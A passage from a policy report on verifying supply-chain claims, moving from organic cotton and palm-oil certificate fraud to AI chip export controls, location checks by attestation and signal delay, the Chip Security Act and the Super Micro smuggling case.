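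In 2020, auditors working for the Global Organic Textile Standard (GOTS), one of the main organic textile labels, found forged certificates for raw cotton. GOTS (2020) said that the forgers had copied the template of the Indian export authority, APEDA, and added QR codes. Buyers who scanned a code reached a clone of APEDA's website, which confirmed that the certificate was real. Because buyers checked the certificate through a link printed on it, the forgers controlled the check as well.

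GOTS knew of 20,000 tonnes of fake material. DFU Publications' *The Global Organic Textile Standard (GOTS)* puts this at about a sixth of India's organic output. GOTS banned 11 companies, ended its contract with one certifier and began checking every incoming raw cotton certificate itself.

Sellers also misused genuine certificates. A New York Times investigation, which the NZ Herald republished in 2022, describes a practice that insiders call "trading paper". A mill buys some certified cotton, sells a larger amount as organic, and alters the certificate to match. Buyers had no central database for checking whether a certificate had already been used. The investigation reported that certified volume could double, triple or quadruple along the chain. For example, if a spinner sells twice the organic yarn that its purchases support, and the weaver does the same with cloth, 10 tonnes of organic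 cotton become 40.

So a trade that promised segregation lacked the running total that even a mass balance scheme needs. Ecotextile News wrote that nobody knew how many transaction certificates existed or how much cotton they covered, and that the industry had never tried some of the tools for reconciling them.

How much of the cotton is fake remains uncertain. One consultant told The New York Times he estimated that between half and four-fifths of the cotton sold as organic from India isn't genuine, but his firm helps brands find authentic organic cotton, so he has a commercial interest in the problem. In *'Misleading'* (2025), The Hans India reported that APEDA rejected later allegations about its programme and defended its annual inspections and unannounced audits.

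The forgeries continued, and in October 2024 GOTS banned five more companies, according to texfash's *Global Organic Textiles Standards Bans 5 Indian Firms for Faking Documents*. One had again used a QR code that led to a spoofed website. Several had documented deliveries by shipping companies that did not exist, and no cotton had moved. UNTP recommends that transport companies sign for the goods they carry, which provides evidence from outside the two trading parties. That is a good idea, but somebody has to check that the transport company is real.

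### Palm oil sold as waste

Palm oil mills produce a watery sludge called palm oil mill effluent (POME) and can skim leftover oil from it. European rules favour biofuel made from this oil because the oil is a waste product, whereas fuel from fresh palm oil can encourage deforestation. Biofuel suppliers in the EU track such material by mass balance. A supplier may therefore mix POME oil with other oils, as long as the POME oil was real and the accounts are right.

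The campaign group Transport & Environment (T&E) tested the claim by comparing total use with total supply. T&E's *Renewable diesel likely contains fraudulent palm oil* says that European fuels contain nearly twice as much POME as is available worldwide. Citing the same analysis, trans.info reports that over 2 million tonnes were used in 2023, compared with an estimated 1 million available. T&E concludes that much of the "waste" is probably fresh palm oil.

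The conclusion depends on the second number, which is hard to determine because it requires estimating how much oil the mills could recover from their sludge. In a reply to T&E, *Current POME-based biofuels in EU fall within current production potential*, the consultancy studio Gear Up argues the opposite. Even so, it recommends more regular audits at the mills and better figures on past production. S&P Global agrees with T&E on the quantities. It reports that declared volumes had exceeded global production potential and that several EU governments had raised concerns.

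In February 2026 Indonesia's Attorney General's Office named 11 people and 12 associated companies as suspects, alleging that exporters had declared crude palm oil as POME or other by-products. *Green fuel compromised by dirty trade*, from the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency, dates the shipments to 2022–24. The Straits Times' *Indonesia arrests 11 for alleged corruption over palm oil exports* gives 2020 to 2024 and puts the state's losses at 10.6 to 14.3 trillion rupiah (roughly 800 million to 1.1 billion Singapore dollars). Three of the suspects are public officials, who allegedly took kickbacks to let the false classifications through. In June the case reached the prosecutors who would take it to court, according to SINDOnews' *Kejagung Limpahkan 11 Tersangka Kasus POME ke Kejaksaan* (2026), so these are still allegations.

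The exporters allegedly wanted to avoid export levies and a requirement to sell part of their palm oil at home, a motive that had little to do with European climate policy. But one of the suspect companies also held a certificate from the main biofuel scheme and supplied companies based in the EU. If the allegations are true, a European customer could have kept perfect mass balance accounts of the "waste" it bought and sold, even though every tonne was mislabelled oil exported under a false customs code.

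UNTP recommends the method T&E used and explains why individual audits can't replace it. If a thousand businesses each overclaim by 2%, their books may all balance, but the scheme's total will exceed what the world produces. A total above world production proves that something is wrong, but there could still be plenty of fraud if the total is lower.

### What laboratory tests add

A laboratory test can provide evidence that doesn't depend on the seller's paperwork. To check geographical origin, laboratories often measure stable isotopes, which are heavier and lighter forms of the same element. Their proportions in rainwater vary by region, and crops take up those proportions as they grow. The laboratory compares a shipment with reference samples from the claimed region.

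Blending can defeat isotope testing because the test measures an average. Suppose genuine cotton from one region measures 20 on some isotope scale, give or take 2, and cotton from elsewhere measures 30. A shipment with 20% foreign cotton would average about 22, which is still within the normal range, so the laboratory would accept it. An equal mix of two foreign cottons that measure 10 and 30 would also average 20, so a shipment with no genuine cotton could pass.

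Testing errors matter even when shipments aren't blended. If 50 of 1,000 shipments are false, a test that catches 90% of false shipments and wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones would flag 45 false shipments and about 48 genuine ones. More than half of the flagged shipments would be genuine, so a positive result would justify investigating the seller but not banning them.

Genetic tests check for material that should be absent, so they can pick up smaller amounts. They work well if nearly all the ordinary product is GM, as seems true of Indian cotton. The Tribune's *Illegal Herbicide-Tolerant Bt cotton covers 30% of India's cotton area* reports a study in which 98.2% of field samples carried at least one GM trait. At that rate, even a perfect test for those traits would miss about 2% of substitutions, because some ordinary cotton has none of them.

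The real rate could be higher. The Indian Express' *Up to 30 per cent of cotton area under 'illegal' GM hybrids* (2026) reports that the study used 227 samples from 16 districts chosen as hotspots, so it may not represent India as a whole. The researchers tested seeds and leaves, which are easier to test than finished cloth because spinning, bleaching and dyeing damage or remove the DNA. Some GM material can reach honest farmers through stray pollen or shared machinery. A scheme that tolerates a small percentage for their sake also lets a cheat blend in GM material up to that percentage.

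None of these tests measures "organic" itself. Constant's later grain was not GM, so a GM test would have come back clean whether he sold it pure or blended. Chemical residues can expose a sprayed crop, but only if the inspector takes a sample before the residues wash away. DNA tests can't distinguish oil recovered from POME from ordinary palm oil, because both come from the same fruit. Testing acidity helps somewhat, because waste oil tends to be more acidic, but the Indonesian case allegedly involved crude palm oil with a high acid content.

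### The case for letting goods mix

Supporters of mass balance argue that segregation, even if it is safer against cheating, is often too expensive or physically impossible. The Mission Possible Partnership, which promotes cleaner heavy industry, makes this case in a guide for corporate buyers. A chemical company can feed plant-based, recycled and fossil raw materials into the same network of factories. To keep them separate, it would have to build a second network, and at first there might be too little recycled material to fill it. Mass balance lets the company start with its existing factories and lets customers pay extra for the cleaner share.

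The argument applies especially to small producers. A mill is unlikely to reserve a tank for a farmer who delivers two tonnes of certified fruit a month, so under segregation the farmer may have to sell it as uncertified. Mass balance lets the mill mix the fruit with the rest and record two certified tonnes. This follows from the costs, but it doesn't show how much of the premium the farmer would get.

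USDA's example of an organic egg shows what segregation requires. The corn for the chicken feed passes through trucks, a grain elevator, a trader, rented storage, a broker, a train and a barge before it reaches the company that supplies the feed maker. If one container along the way is badly cleaned, the whole load can lose its organic status and its higher price. USDA estimates that its tighter rules will cost businesses and certifiers about $14 million to $19 million a year, and expects the benefits to be larger. The estimate covers only the added checks, not the separate bins that companies were already paying for.

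The usual objection to mass balance is that buyers misread the label. A shopper who sees "recycled" on a bottle will probably assume that the bottle contains recycled plastic. The Mission Possible Partnership supports mass balance but calls it complex and hard to explain, and warns that poor communication can lead to misrepresented claims. It also says that many companies regard the method as a stopgap until full segregation, and that some critics think it delays full segregation. These admissions carry some weight because they come from a supporter, but they don't measure how many shoppers are confused.

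The objection is strongest when buyers have what ISO calls item-based expectations. If a parent buys organic milk to avoid pesticides, mixing in ordinary milk defeats that purpose. Constant's customers didn't get the segregation they had paid for either, but that could be treated as fraud under the law, whereas under mass balance a buyer can misunderstand what they are getting even when everyone has followed the rules.

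### What carries over to chips and data

Chips avoid several of these problems. Accelerators in the same rack stay distinct, and an inspector can read each one's serial number. A registry can reject a serial number that someone has already used, whereas the cotton trade had no central way to reject reused certificates. The cloned website is still a warning for chip verification. If a chip sends an attestation with a link for checking it, the verifier should ignore the link and get the manufacturer's key independently.

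Announced annual visits would also be a weak check on AI chips. A company could move its chips after the inspector leaves, just as a farmer can spray a field the week after an inspection.

Training data has more in common with Constant's corn. A licence, like organic status, normally leaves no trace in the product, so a supplier that labels scraped articles as licensed can get them past every later control. Checking against a ceiling can still help a bit. If a data broker claims to have licensed 5 million different articles from a newspaper that has published only 2 million, the claim can't be right. But the ceiling limits only the number of distinct works, not copies, and the check won't catch a broker who stays below it.

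Many people also knew something about Constant's grain, because other farmers grew it, truckers moved it, and one supplier took him to court over $2.5 million in unpaid bills. A competitor could see that there was too much of it. A developer can download a pirated library with far fewer people involved.

The best argument for mass balance is also much weaker for data. Chemical companies mix their materials because a second set of plants would be very expensive, whereas a developer can put licensed and unlicensed files in separate folders at almost no cost. Identifying the licensed files may take a lot of work, but a mass balance account would need the same information. Separation becomes impractical only once training starts, after the developer has chosen which files to include.

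## Tying a claim to the chip: electronic identity and location checks

Inspectors who count chips need to know that each chip is the one on their list. They can identify an AI accelerator by a sticker, a serial number stored in its electronics, or a secret key inside the chip. These differ mainly in how hard they are to copy.

Stickers are easy to put on a dummy server. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, cite a US indictment alleging that smugglers staged dummy servers for inspectors, with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers attached. They recommend that inspectors examine the labels for tampering and check that the machines run.

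A stored serial number is harder to change, and software can read thousands of them without anyone opening a rack. But the number isn't secret, and an inspector who reads it on a screen must trust the operator's software to display the real one. An operator with a list of the numbers the inspector expects could write a program that displays them.

A secret key avoids this problem because the chip never has to reveal it. The manufacturer gives each chip its own key, which the chip uses to sign messages, and seeing those signatures doesn't help anyone forge new ones.

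| Carrier of identity | What the inspector checks | What a cheat needs |
|---|---|---|
| Sticker | The printed number | A label printer |
| Stored serial number | The number that the software reports | The right number and control of the software |
| Secret key | A newly made signature | The key, or a connection to the real chip |

Avellar and Grunewald suggest reading serial numbers as a quick screen and then confirming the result by attestation on a powered-on chip. That seems sensible, because attestation is more secure but takes more time and effort.

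### How a chip proves its identity

An attestation works roughly like this:

1. The verifier sends the chip a challenge, which is a long random number that nobody has used before.
2. The chip records facts about its own state, such as which firmware it is running, adds the challenge, and signs the whole message with its secret key.
3. The chip sends back the signed message with a certificate, in which the manufacturer vouches for the chip's public key.
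4. The verifier checks the certificate against the manufacturer's public key, and then uses the chip's public key to check the message.
5. The verifier compares the reported state with the values that the manufacturer expects, and looks the chip up in a registry.

The random number prevents an operator from recording a valid reply and replaying it after selling the chip, because the old reply contains the old number. The certificate is needed because anyone can generate a key and sign with it. The verifier also has to get the manufacturer's public key independently, for the same reason that cotton buyers shouldn't have relied on the QR codes on their certificates.

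A valid reply shows that something holding the right key answered a moment ago, but not where it was. An operator could keep the real chip in Shenzhen and put an ordinary computer in Malaysia that forwards each challenge to the chip and returns its reply, with a genuine signature.

### Distance from delay

Forwarding a message takes time, and the verifier can measure it. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, and no signal is faster. If a chip's reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the verifier sent the challenge, the signals covered at most 3,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 km. Light in ordinary optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of that speed, which reduces the distance to about 1,000 km. In general:

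maximum distance = ½ × round-trip time × signal speed

The fibre figure is more realistic, but the light-speed figure is safer because radio links and some special fibres are faster than ordinary fibre. According to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, an adversary could also fool a verifier who assumes normal internet delays by using "dark fibre" (private cable without the usual congestion and detours) to reply sooner than expected. This would not fool a verifier who relies only on the speed of light.

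Suppose the verifier has a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place, in Singapore. The Chinese island of Hainan is almost 2,000 km away, so a chip that answers in 10 milliseconds can't be there. Forwarding the server's message to a chip in Shenzhen wouldn't work either, since the round trip from Singapore takes at least 17 milliseconds. But a chip that answers in 20 milliseconds could be in Shenzhen, or just across the water in Malaysia on a slow network.

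An operator can delay a reply by holding it back or sending it on a longer route, but cannot make it travel faster than light. So a chip can seem farther away than it is, but not nearer, as long as its key stays inside the chip. A fast reply is good evidence that the chip is near the landmark, but a slow one is hardly any evidence of where it is. The check therefore suits an honest owner who wants to prove that a chip is in the right place, but is much less useful for finding a chip whose owner is hiding it.

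Each landmark gives a circle that must contain the chip, and with several landmarks, the chip must be where the circles overlap. Near borders, landmarks have to be close to the chips. The Chinese city of Fuzhou is only about 250 km from Taipei, so a landmark in Taipei needs a reply within 1.7 milliseconds to rule out Fuzhou. Ordinary network equipment alone can add that much delay. The verifier also has to protect the landmarks, because anyone who controls one can falsify its measurements. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) treats network timing as a useful supplement to other checks, but not as sufficient on its own.

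IAPS puts the precision of delay methods at roughly 10 to 1,000 km. At 1,000 km, they can still distinguish Singapore from Shenzhen, but not Taipei from Fuzhou. Satellite positioning would be far more precise, but its signals may not reach chips inside a data centre, and IAPS reports that faking them takes only about $200 of equipment.

### Trials on real hardware

Researchers have demonstrated the basic method on Nvidia's H100 chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, published in 2025, notes that the demonstration used servers in Google's cloud as landmarks, which suggests a verifier may not need to build its own network. Avellar and Grunewald call this prototype "rudimentary".

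In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) examined how a customer who rents a GPU online could check the provider's claims without special access. For one rented B200, a recent Nvidia chip, they used 169 probes around the world from RIPE Atlas, a public network for measuring the internet. One probe recorded a reply too fast to be possible from its registered location, so they discarded it. The other 168 placed the machine within 44 km of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 decoy sites.

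The tightest limit came from a probe that got its reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which puts the machine at most 79 km away if the signal travelled through fibre, or 118 km at light speed. For an older V100, the match was only within 270 km because the nearest reliable probe was farther away. An earlier attempt timed signals from a rented machine, advertised as being in Sofia, to 30 distant landmarks. Its tightest limit was 3,168 km, which ruled out New York and Sydney but not Reykjavik. Accuracy seems to depend mostly on having a landmark nearby.

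Nobody was trying to hide any of these machines. The probes also timed an ordinary network port on the host computer, not a reply that the GPU had calculated. Alpay and Alpay identified the GPU separately, with a "fingerprint" of tiny timing differences between parts of the chip, and put both results in one record protected by hashes. They argue that the fingerprint prevents a stand-in from answering for the real chip. But a shared record doesn't prove that both measurements came from the same place. A stand-in in Sofia could answer the probes while the GPU produced its fingerprint somewhere else.

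Well-equipped adversaries with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its key and have another device answer in its place. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) therefore proposes fingerprinting chips by small manufacturing differences that an owner can't simply copy. Its program makes a GPU's cores race to update a shared counter and records the order in which they succeed. The verifier changes the race each time by supplying a new random seed, so old answers can't be reused.

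Tee and Happel ran the program on 24 rented H200s, using two seeds and ten runs per seed on each chip. For each chip and seed, they registered eight runs and used the other two as tests. The closest registered match belonged to the right chip 98.8% of the time, and 100% of the time when they took the better of two test runs. This is a good result, but picking one chip out of 24 is much easier than picking one out of a million. Even if the single-run error rate stayed at 1.2%, a check of 100,000 chips would misidentify about 1,200 of them. Tee and Happel acknowledge that they haven't tested whether fingerprints survive transport, restarts or changes in temperature.

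Nor did the trial measure location, and combining the two looks hard. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds. If that time varies by just 1%, the variation is 29 milliseconds, which corresponds to 4,350 km at light speed. To locate a chip to within 100 km, the verifier would have to predict the running time to about one part in 4,000. An operator who found a way to run the program slightly faster could use the time saved to move the chip. (Happel works at TamperSec, a hardware security company, which may benefit commercially from doubts about today's keys. That is a reason to want the test repeated by others, though the code and data are public.)

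### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia, the largest seller of AI accelerators, now offers Fleet Intelligence, a service that combines attestation with location estimates. Nvidia describes it mainly as a tool for looking after large numbers of GPUs. The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent collects data such as power use, temperature, workload, hardware errors and the state of the network connections, and sends it to Nvidia's cloud service. It only reads data and doesn't change the server's settings, and Nvidia has published the agent's source code so that customers can see what it sends.

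The agent can also request signed measurements of each GPU's state. A separate Nvidia service checks the signature and compares the measurements with the values expected for that firmware, then returns a pass or a fail. These checks run daily or on demand.

Fleet Intelligence monitors Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but supports attestation only on the last two generations. This leaves out Hopper chips such as the H100 and H200. Hopper hardware can probably support attestation, since Intel (2026) lists the H100 among the GPUs that its own attestation service can check. Until Nvidia adds support, a Hopper chip's identity in Fleet Intelligence depends on what the server's software reports.

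Nvidia's launch post doesn't explain how the service estimates location. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*, which relays a Reuters report, the software measures delays in communication with Nvidia's servers and is about as accurate as other internet-based location services. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) adds that the software uses other data from the server. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best.

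Using the service was originally optional for customers. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use it. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the service already monitors more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that Nvidia will also keep inspecting customers' sites. The monitored GPUs are about 0.5% of the estimated 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide.

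Voltgrid News found no start date for the requirement, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia hasn't disclosed any penalties for ignoring it. The requirement's reach is also unclear. Many chips pass through distributors and then through many small resellers. A shell company that buys servers from one of these resellers and doesn't intend to run a cloud business has little reason to install the agent.

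Nvidia makes the chips, issues their certificates, runs the servers that time the replies, and earns its revenue from the customers it is checking. It has a reason to catch smugglers, because a scandal could bring tighter export rules, but it also has a reason not to investigate a large customer too closely. Outside verifiers could run their own landmarks and attestation services, and Intel already runs an attestation service, but they would still need to trust Nvidia's certificates.

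### Silent chips and offline sites

A chip that doesn't respond to a check may have been smuggled, but it may also be broken, switched off, or behind a recently reconfigured firewall. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year because of hardware faults. At that rate, a fleet of 100,000 would lose about 450 chips a year to faults, not counting power cuts and network problems.

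IAPS suggests using a chip's silence to decide where to investigate. A regulator that treated every silent chip as smuggled would accuse many honest owners, but if it ignored silence, smugglers could avoid detection by unplugging their chips. A regulator might wait for the owner's explanation when one chip stops answering, but send an inspector if 500 chips in the same building stop answering over a weekend.

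Delay checks also work only once chips are installed and connected to a network, so they can't detect diversion during shipping or storage. A deadline for the first check-in would help. If a chip left the factory in March and still hasn't responded to a check by September, the buyer should have to show where it is. Some legitimate buyers store chips for months while they finish a building, so the deadline would need exceptions, and somebody would have to verify them.

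Other chips never go online because their owners keep sensitive systems off the internet. For these, Avellar and Grunewald consider several kinds of inspection. In-person visits are the most reliable and most expensive. Fixed cameras can watch the racks continuously, as the IAEA's do at nuclear sites. An auditor can also direct staff around the building over live video. AI-generated video could undermine both remote methods, so Avellar and Grunewald recommend unpredictable requests, such as asking staff to hold up a code or open a particular server.

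They also discuss random return requests, an idea from earlier work on chip smuggling. The regulator picks a serial number at random, and the owner has 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a nearby US embassy or trade office. This saves the inspector a trip, and data centres already have routines for swapping out chips. But two days is enough time to fly a chip from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur, so an owner could hide that it had been moved. Avellar and Grunewald suggest requiring an established carrier, which makes this harder because the carrier has its own record of where it collected the parcel. Staff receiving the chips would need training to recognise replicas and swapped serial numbers.

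### Who is using the chip

A chip can pass every location check while a customer in another country uses it over the internet. For example, a Chinese company that can't import H100s could rent H100s located in Malaysia. The U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, issued a rule to close this gap (BIS, 2026). The rule took effect on 19 November 2026.

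The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the sender knows that the data centre will provide significant computing power to certain companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that these are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, an official measure of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this equals about 750 H100s. If an operator links several data centres to share work, their combined capacity counts toward the threshold.

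The rule can also cover chips that arrived years ago. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that if a data centre later starts renting restricted amounts of computing power to one of these companies, it needs authorisation even though the chips haven't moved. Operators that were already doing so have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use.

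Signal delay doesn't show who is using a chip remotely. BIS expects exporters to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns them, and to treat a data centre's refusal to provide this information as a warning sign. The evidence about remote use is therefore paperwork, which has the usual weakness that a customer can hide behind a shell company. Avellar and Grunewald also propose audits of how much computing power a cloud company provides to each customer. An auditor could compare these amounts with the company's total capacity, but would still need to know who the customers really are.

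The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion higher there. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. Even if an exporter's claim that chips are "installed in Malaysia" is true, the regulator may now also need to know whether the shipment had a licence and who rents the chips.

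### The Chip Security Act

Congress has been working on a law to require some of these checks. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) reported the plan for the House bill in May, and members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in both chambers that month. The bill called for location verification but didn't prescribe a method. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the version that Avellar and Grunewald quote. That version called for verification using techniques feasible at the time of enactment, which would include signal delay.

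A later version is much broader. In June 2026 Representative Bill Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed adding the Act to the annual defence bill with a list of acceptable "chip security mechanisms":

- regular audits or inventories at the approved site
- regular statements by an American company, or another that the Secretary of Commerce considers reliable, that it can account for all its chips
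- signal-delay checks through a trusted landmark server
- any other mechanism, or combination, that the Secretary thinks can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip

The text calls the company statements "attestations", but no device signs them, so they are closer to ordinary certification. American companies would have to certify that they keep continuous, secure control of the chips, including during repair and disposal. This would suit an American cloud company that runs its own data centres abroad, because it could comply without any of its chips sending a signal.

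The June text would allow Commerce to accept inspections and paperwork alone. It could also set different requirements for different regions and companies, for example accepting statements from a large American company while requiring delay checks from a small firm in a country with a lot of smuggling. That flexibility seems reasonable because many sites are offline or unsuited to delay checks. The risk is that Commerce accepts the weaker options everywhere because companies prefer them.

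Under this version, Commerce would report to Congress within 210 days and issue a final rule within a year of the law's enactment. If a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was still in an acceptable place, the rule could require the company to tell BIS after a reasonable time for repairs. A failed confirmation would then have a legal consequence without being treated as proof of smuggling. Commerce could also keep a record of each chip's location and current user. The Secretary could waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness, but only after meeting other conditions and notifying Congress.

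The Act is not yet law. In early December 2026 Eastland reported in *Business Standard* that the last lawmaker whose approval it needed had agreed to include it in the final defence bill, along with two other measures on chip exports. Eastland reports that the bills had changed only slightly and describes the requirement as "location tracking or inventory monitoring"; the "or" suggests that the inspection option has survived. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, as it has done every year for half a century.

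### Objections and replies

Chip companies opposed the Act for most of its history. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade groups called its tracking requirements "burdensome" in a letter to the House committee and asked for a feasibility study first. An industry group that included Nvidia also argued that tracking was untested and perhaps technically impossible. Some critics thought the original 180-day deadline was unrealistic, because major changes to a chip's design take two or three years.

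Proponents reply that the method needs no new design. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, told Transformer that, according to Nvidia's own documentation, the chips already contain the necessary key. (Transformer discloses that the institute helps fund its publisher.) The June text also says that it does not direct Commerce to require a location mechanism that involves physical changes to hardware. Nvidia's decision to require its customers to use Fleet Intelligence has further weakened the feasibility objection, since its industry group had doubted this kind of technology.

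Avellar and Grunewald, citing IAPS, estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the landmark network $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The network estimate assumes 100 to 500 servers at $25,000 each. IAPS's own summary gives a lower total, under $1 million to set up and maintain a software-only system for several years, presumably because it assumes far fewer landmarks. Even the highest annual estimate is only about 0.5% of the $2.4 billion that, according to Eastland, Nvidia made from less advanced chips in China in the three months to October.

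Those estimates are for the manufacturer and leave out the work customers would have to do. They also come from a small circle of researchers. Grunewald works at IAPS, which has proposed delay-based verification, so Avellar and Grunewald's rating of it as highly effective is not fully independent. IAPS doesn't sell the technology, but a test by someone with no stake in the idea would be more convincing.

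The security objection is that any tracking software gives attackers another program to target and sends information about customers' machines to an outside company. Software experts told Reuters that Nvidia could verify locations without making its products less secure (*Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*). Customers can check this, at least on their own servers, because the Fleet Intelligence agent's code is published. Even if the software is secure, customers may not want their supplier to know how busy their GPUs are, because that can be commercially sensitive.

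China's main cybersecurity regulator has gone further and summoned Nvidia to ask whether its chips contain backdoors, hidden ways for the United States to get past their security features. Nvidia denies that they do. Signal-delay checks need neither a backdoor nor a kill switch, which is a means of disabling a chip remotely. The June text also says that it doesn't direct Commerce to require kill switches or features that stop a chip from working outside a permitted area, but it doesn't ban them. IAPS mentions that regulators might in future remotely lock or slow chips in restricted places, once chips have the right features. A Chinese buyer could therefore accept that today's chips have no kill switch and still worry that tracking will lead to remote control later.

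In 2025, Nvidia was concerned that such worries would also cost it customers outside China. If governments see American chips as surveillance devices, some may buy from Huawei instead, even though its chips are lower in quality and available in smaller numbers. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument, but it could still be right, and there is little evidence so far on how foreign buyers would react.

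Supporters answer that tracking could make chips easier to sell abroad. IAPS argues that reliable checks would reduce the need to restrict whole countries, and the June text calls for Commerce to consider looser export rules for chips with such checks. A reseller's experience gives this some support. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American company with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that the new licence rules were slowing down honest customers who had already passed background checks. He was willing to commit to installing Fleet Intelligence if it would help those customers get approval.

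## What the chip-smuggling cases show

Signal-based location checks are too new to have played much part in the smuggling cases made public so far. Sellers and governments relied on three older checks:

- In an end-use declaration, the buyer states who will use the chips and where, and promises not to pass them on without permission.
- In customer screening, the seller looks into who the buyer is and compares its name with government lists. The US Commerce Department keeps one called the Entity List. Exports to companies on it need a licence, which the department usually refuses.
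- In a visit after delivery, someone from the seller, the chipmaker or a government goes to see whether the chips are where the buyer said they would be.

Nvidia asks buyers of its high-end servers for a declaration and an inspection, according to GZERO Media. But it often leaves the inspection to local salespeople at Nvidia or at Super Micro, an American server maker, who have a reason to want the sale to go through. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*, the rules at Super Micro's Taiwanese subsidiary allow it to sell servers with Nvidia's B300 chips only to buyers on an approved list, and require both companies to visit the buyer's site for orders of eight or more servers.

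The seller screens the company named in the declaration, and the inspector visits the address given there, so one well-prepared lie can get past all three checks.

| Case | Goods | Checks at issue | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | $2.5 billion of servers bought by a company in Southeast Asia | Declarations, company audits, a government visit | One guilty plea, one plea of not guilty, one defendant a fugitive when charged |
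| Operation Gatekeeper | $160.8 million of chips bought or sought | Customer screening, shipping documents | One man and his company pleaded guilty; prosecutors charged two others |
| EarthMade Computer | Over $300 million of servers | Declarations | Owner indicted and arrested |
| Taiwan | 130 servers, of which 74 left | All three, allegedly with inside help | Nine people indicted |

### The Super Micro case

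In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people connected with Super Micro: its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, a manager in its Taiwan office, and a contractor, Ting-Wei Sun. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, they had a company in Southeast Asia order servers as if for its own use and then send them on to China. Prosecutors call the buyer "Company-1". Bloomberg identified it as OBON, a Bangkok firm linked to Thailand's national AI programme, and named Alibaba among the final customers, according to AsiaOne's *US suspects Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand, Bloomberg News reports*. Alibaba said it has no business relationship with OBON and has never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centres, according to The Star's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba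 via Thailand* (2026).

Prosecutors allege that the declarations naming Company-1 as the end user were false. Super Micro's compliance staff noticed that something was wrong, and as the orders grew, they put shipments on hold and started audits. Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) summarises the indictment's allegations that Liaw and the Taiwan manager then worked to get the holds lifted, and that the manager arranged a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases for data-centre space.

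The group also allegedly staged thousands of dummy servers where the real ones were supposed to be, some of them for a company audit in August 2025. Before a Commerce Department inspection that December, Sun and a broker allegedly moved labels and serial-number stickers onto some of the same dummies. Surveillance cameras recorded the preparations. The Justice Department calls this an attempt to pass the inspection, so it's unclear whether the dummies fooled the inspector.

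If the indictment is right, the compliance team was right to be suspicious, but a senior executive overruled them. Better stickers would not have prevented that. Requiring an attestation from each server would probably have exposed the dummy servers, because they didn't work, but only if someone other than the friendly auditor had asked for it.

*Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026) reports that an earlier company review also found no evidence of diversion. A board member examined 11 export transactions in 2024, when court records suggest the alleged scheme was already running. The sample was small, and a second investigation looked at more. It ended in August 2026 without finding evidence that current senior managers knew of the alleged smuggling, though Super Micro had dismissed several employees for breaking its policies.

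In October 2026 Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due to stand trial in March 2027.

News reports give the size of the case as either $2.5 billion or $510 million. The $2.5 billion is everything that Company-1 bought from Super Micro in 2024 and 2025, which is more than prosecutors allege was smuggled. The $510 million covers only servers assembled in the United States that, prosecutors allege, the group diverted to China in a few weeks between late April and mid-May 2025. It is probably too low as a total, because the indictment says the group diverted "most" of the servers that Company-1 ordered at the defendants' direction. That suggests a total above $1.25 billion, but the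 indictment gives no exact figure.

### Relabelled chips and false end users

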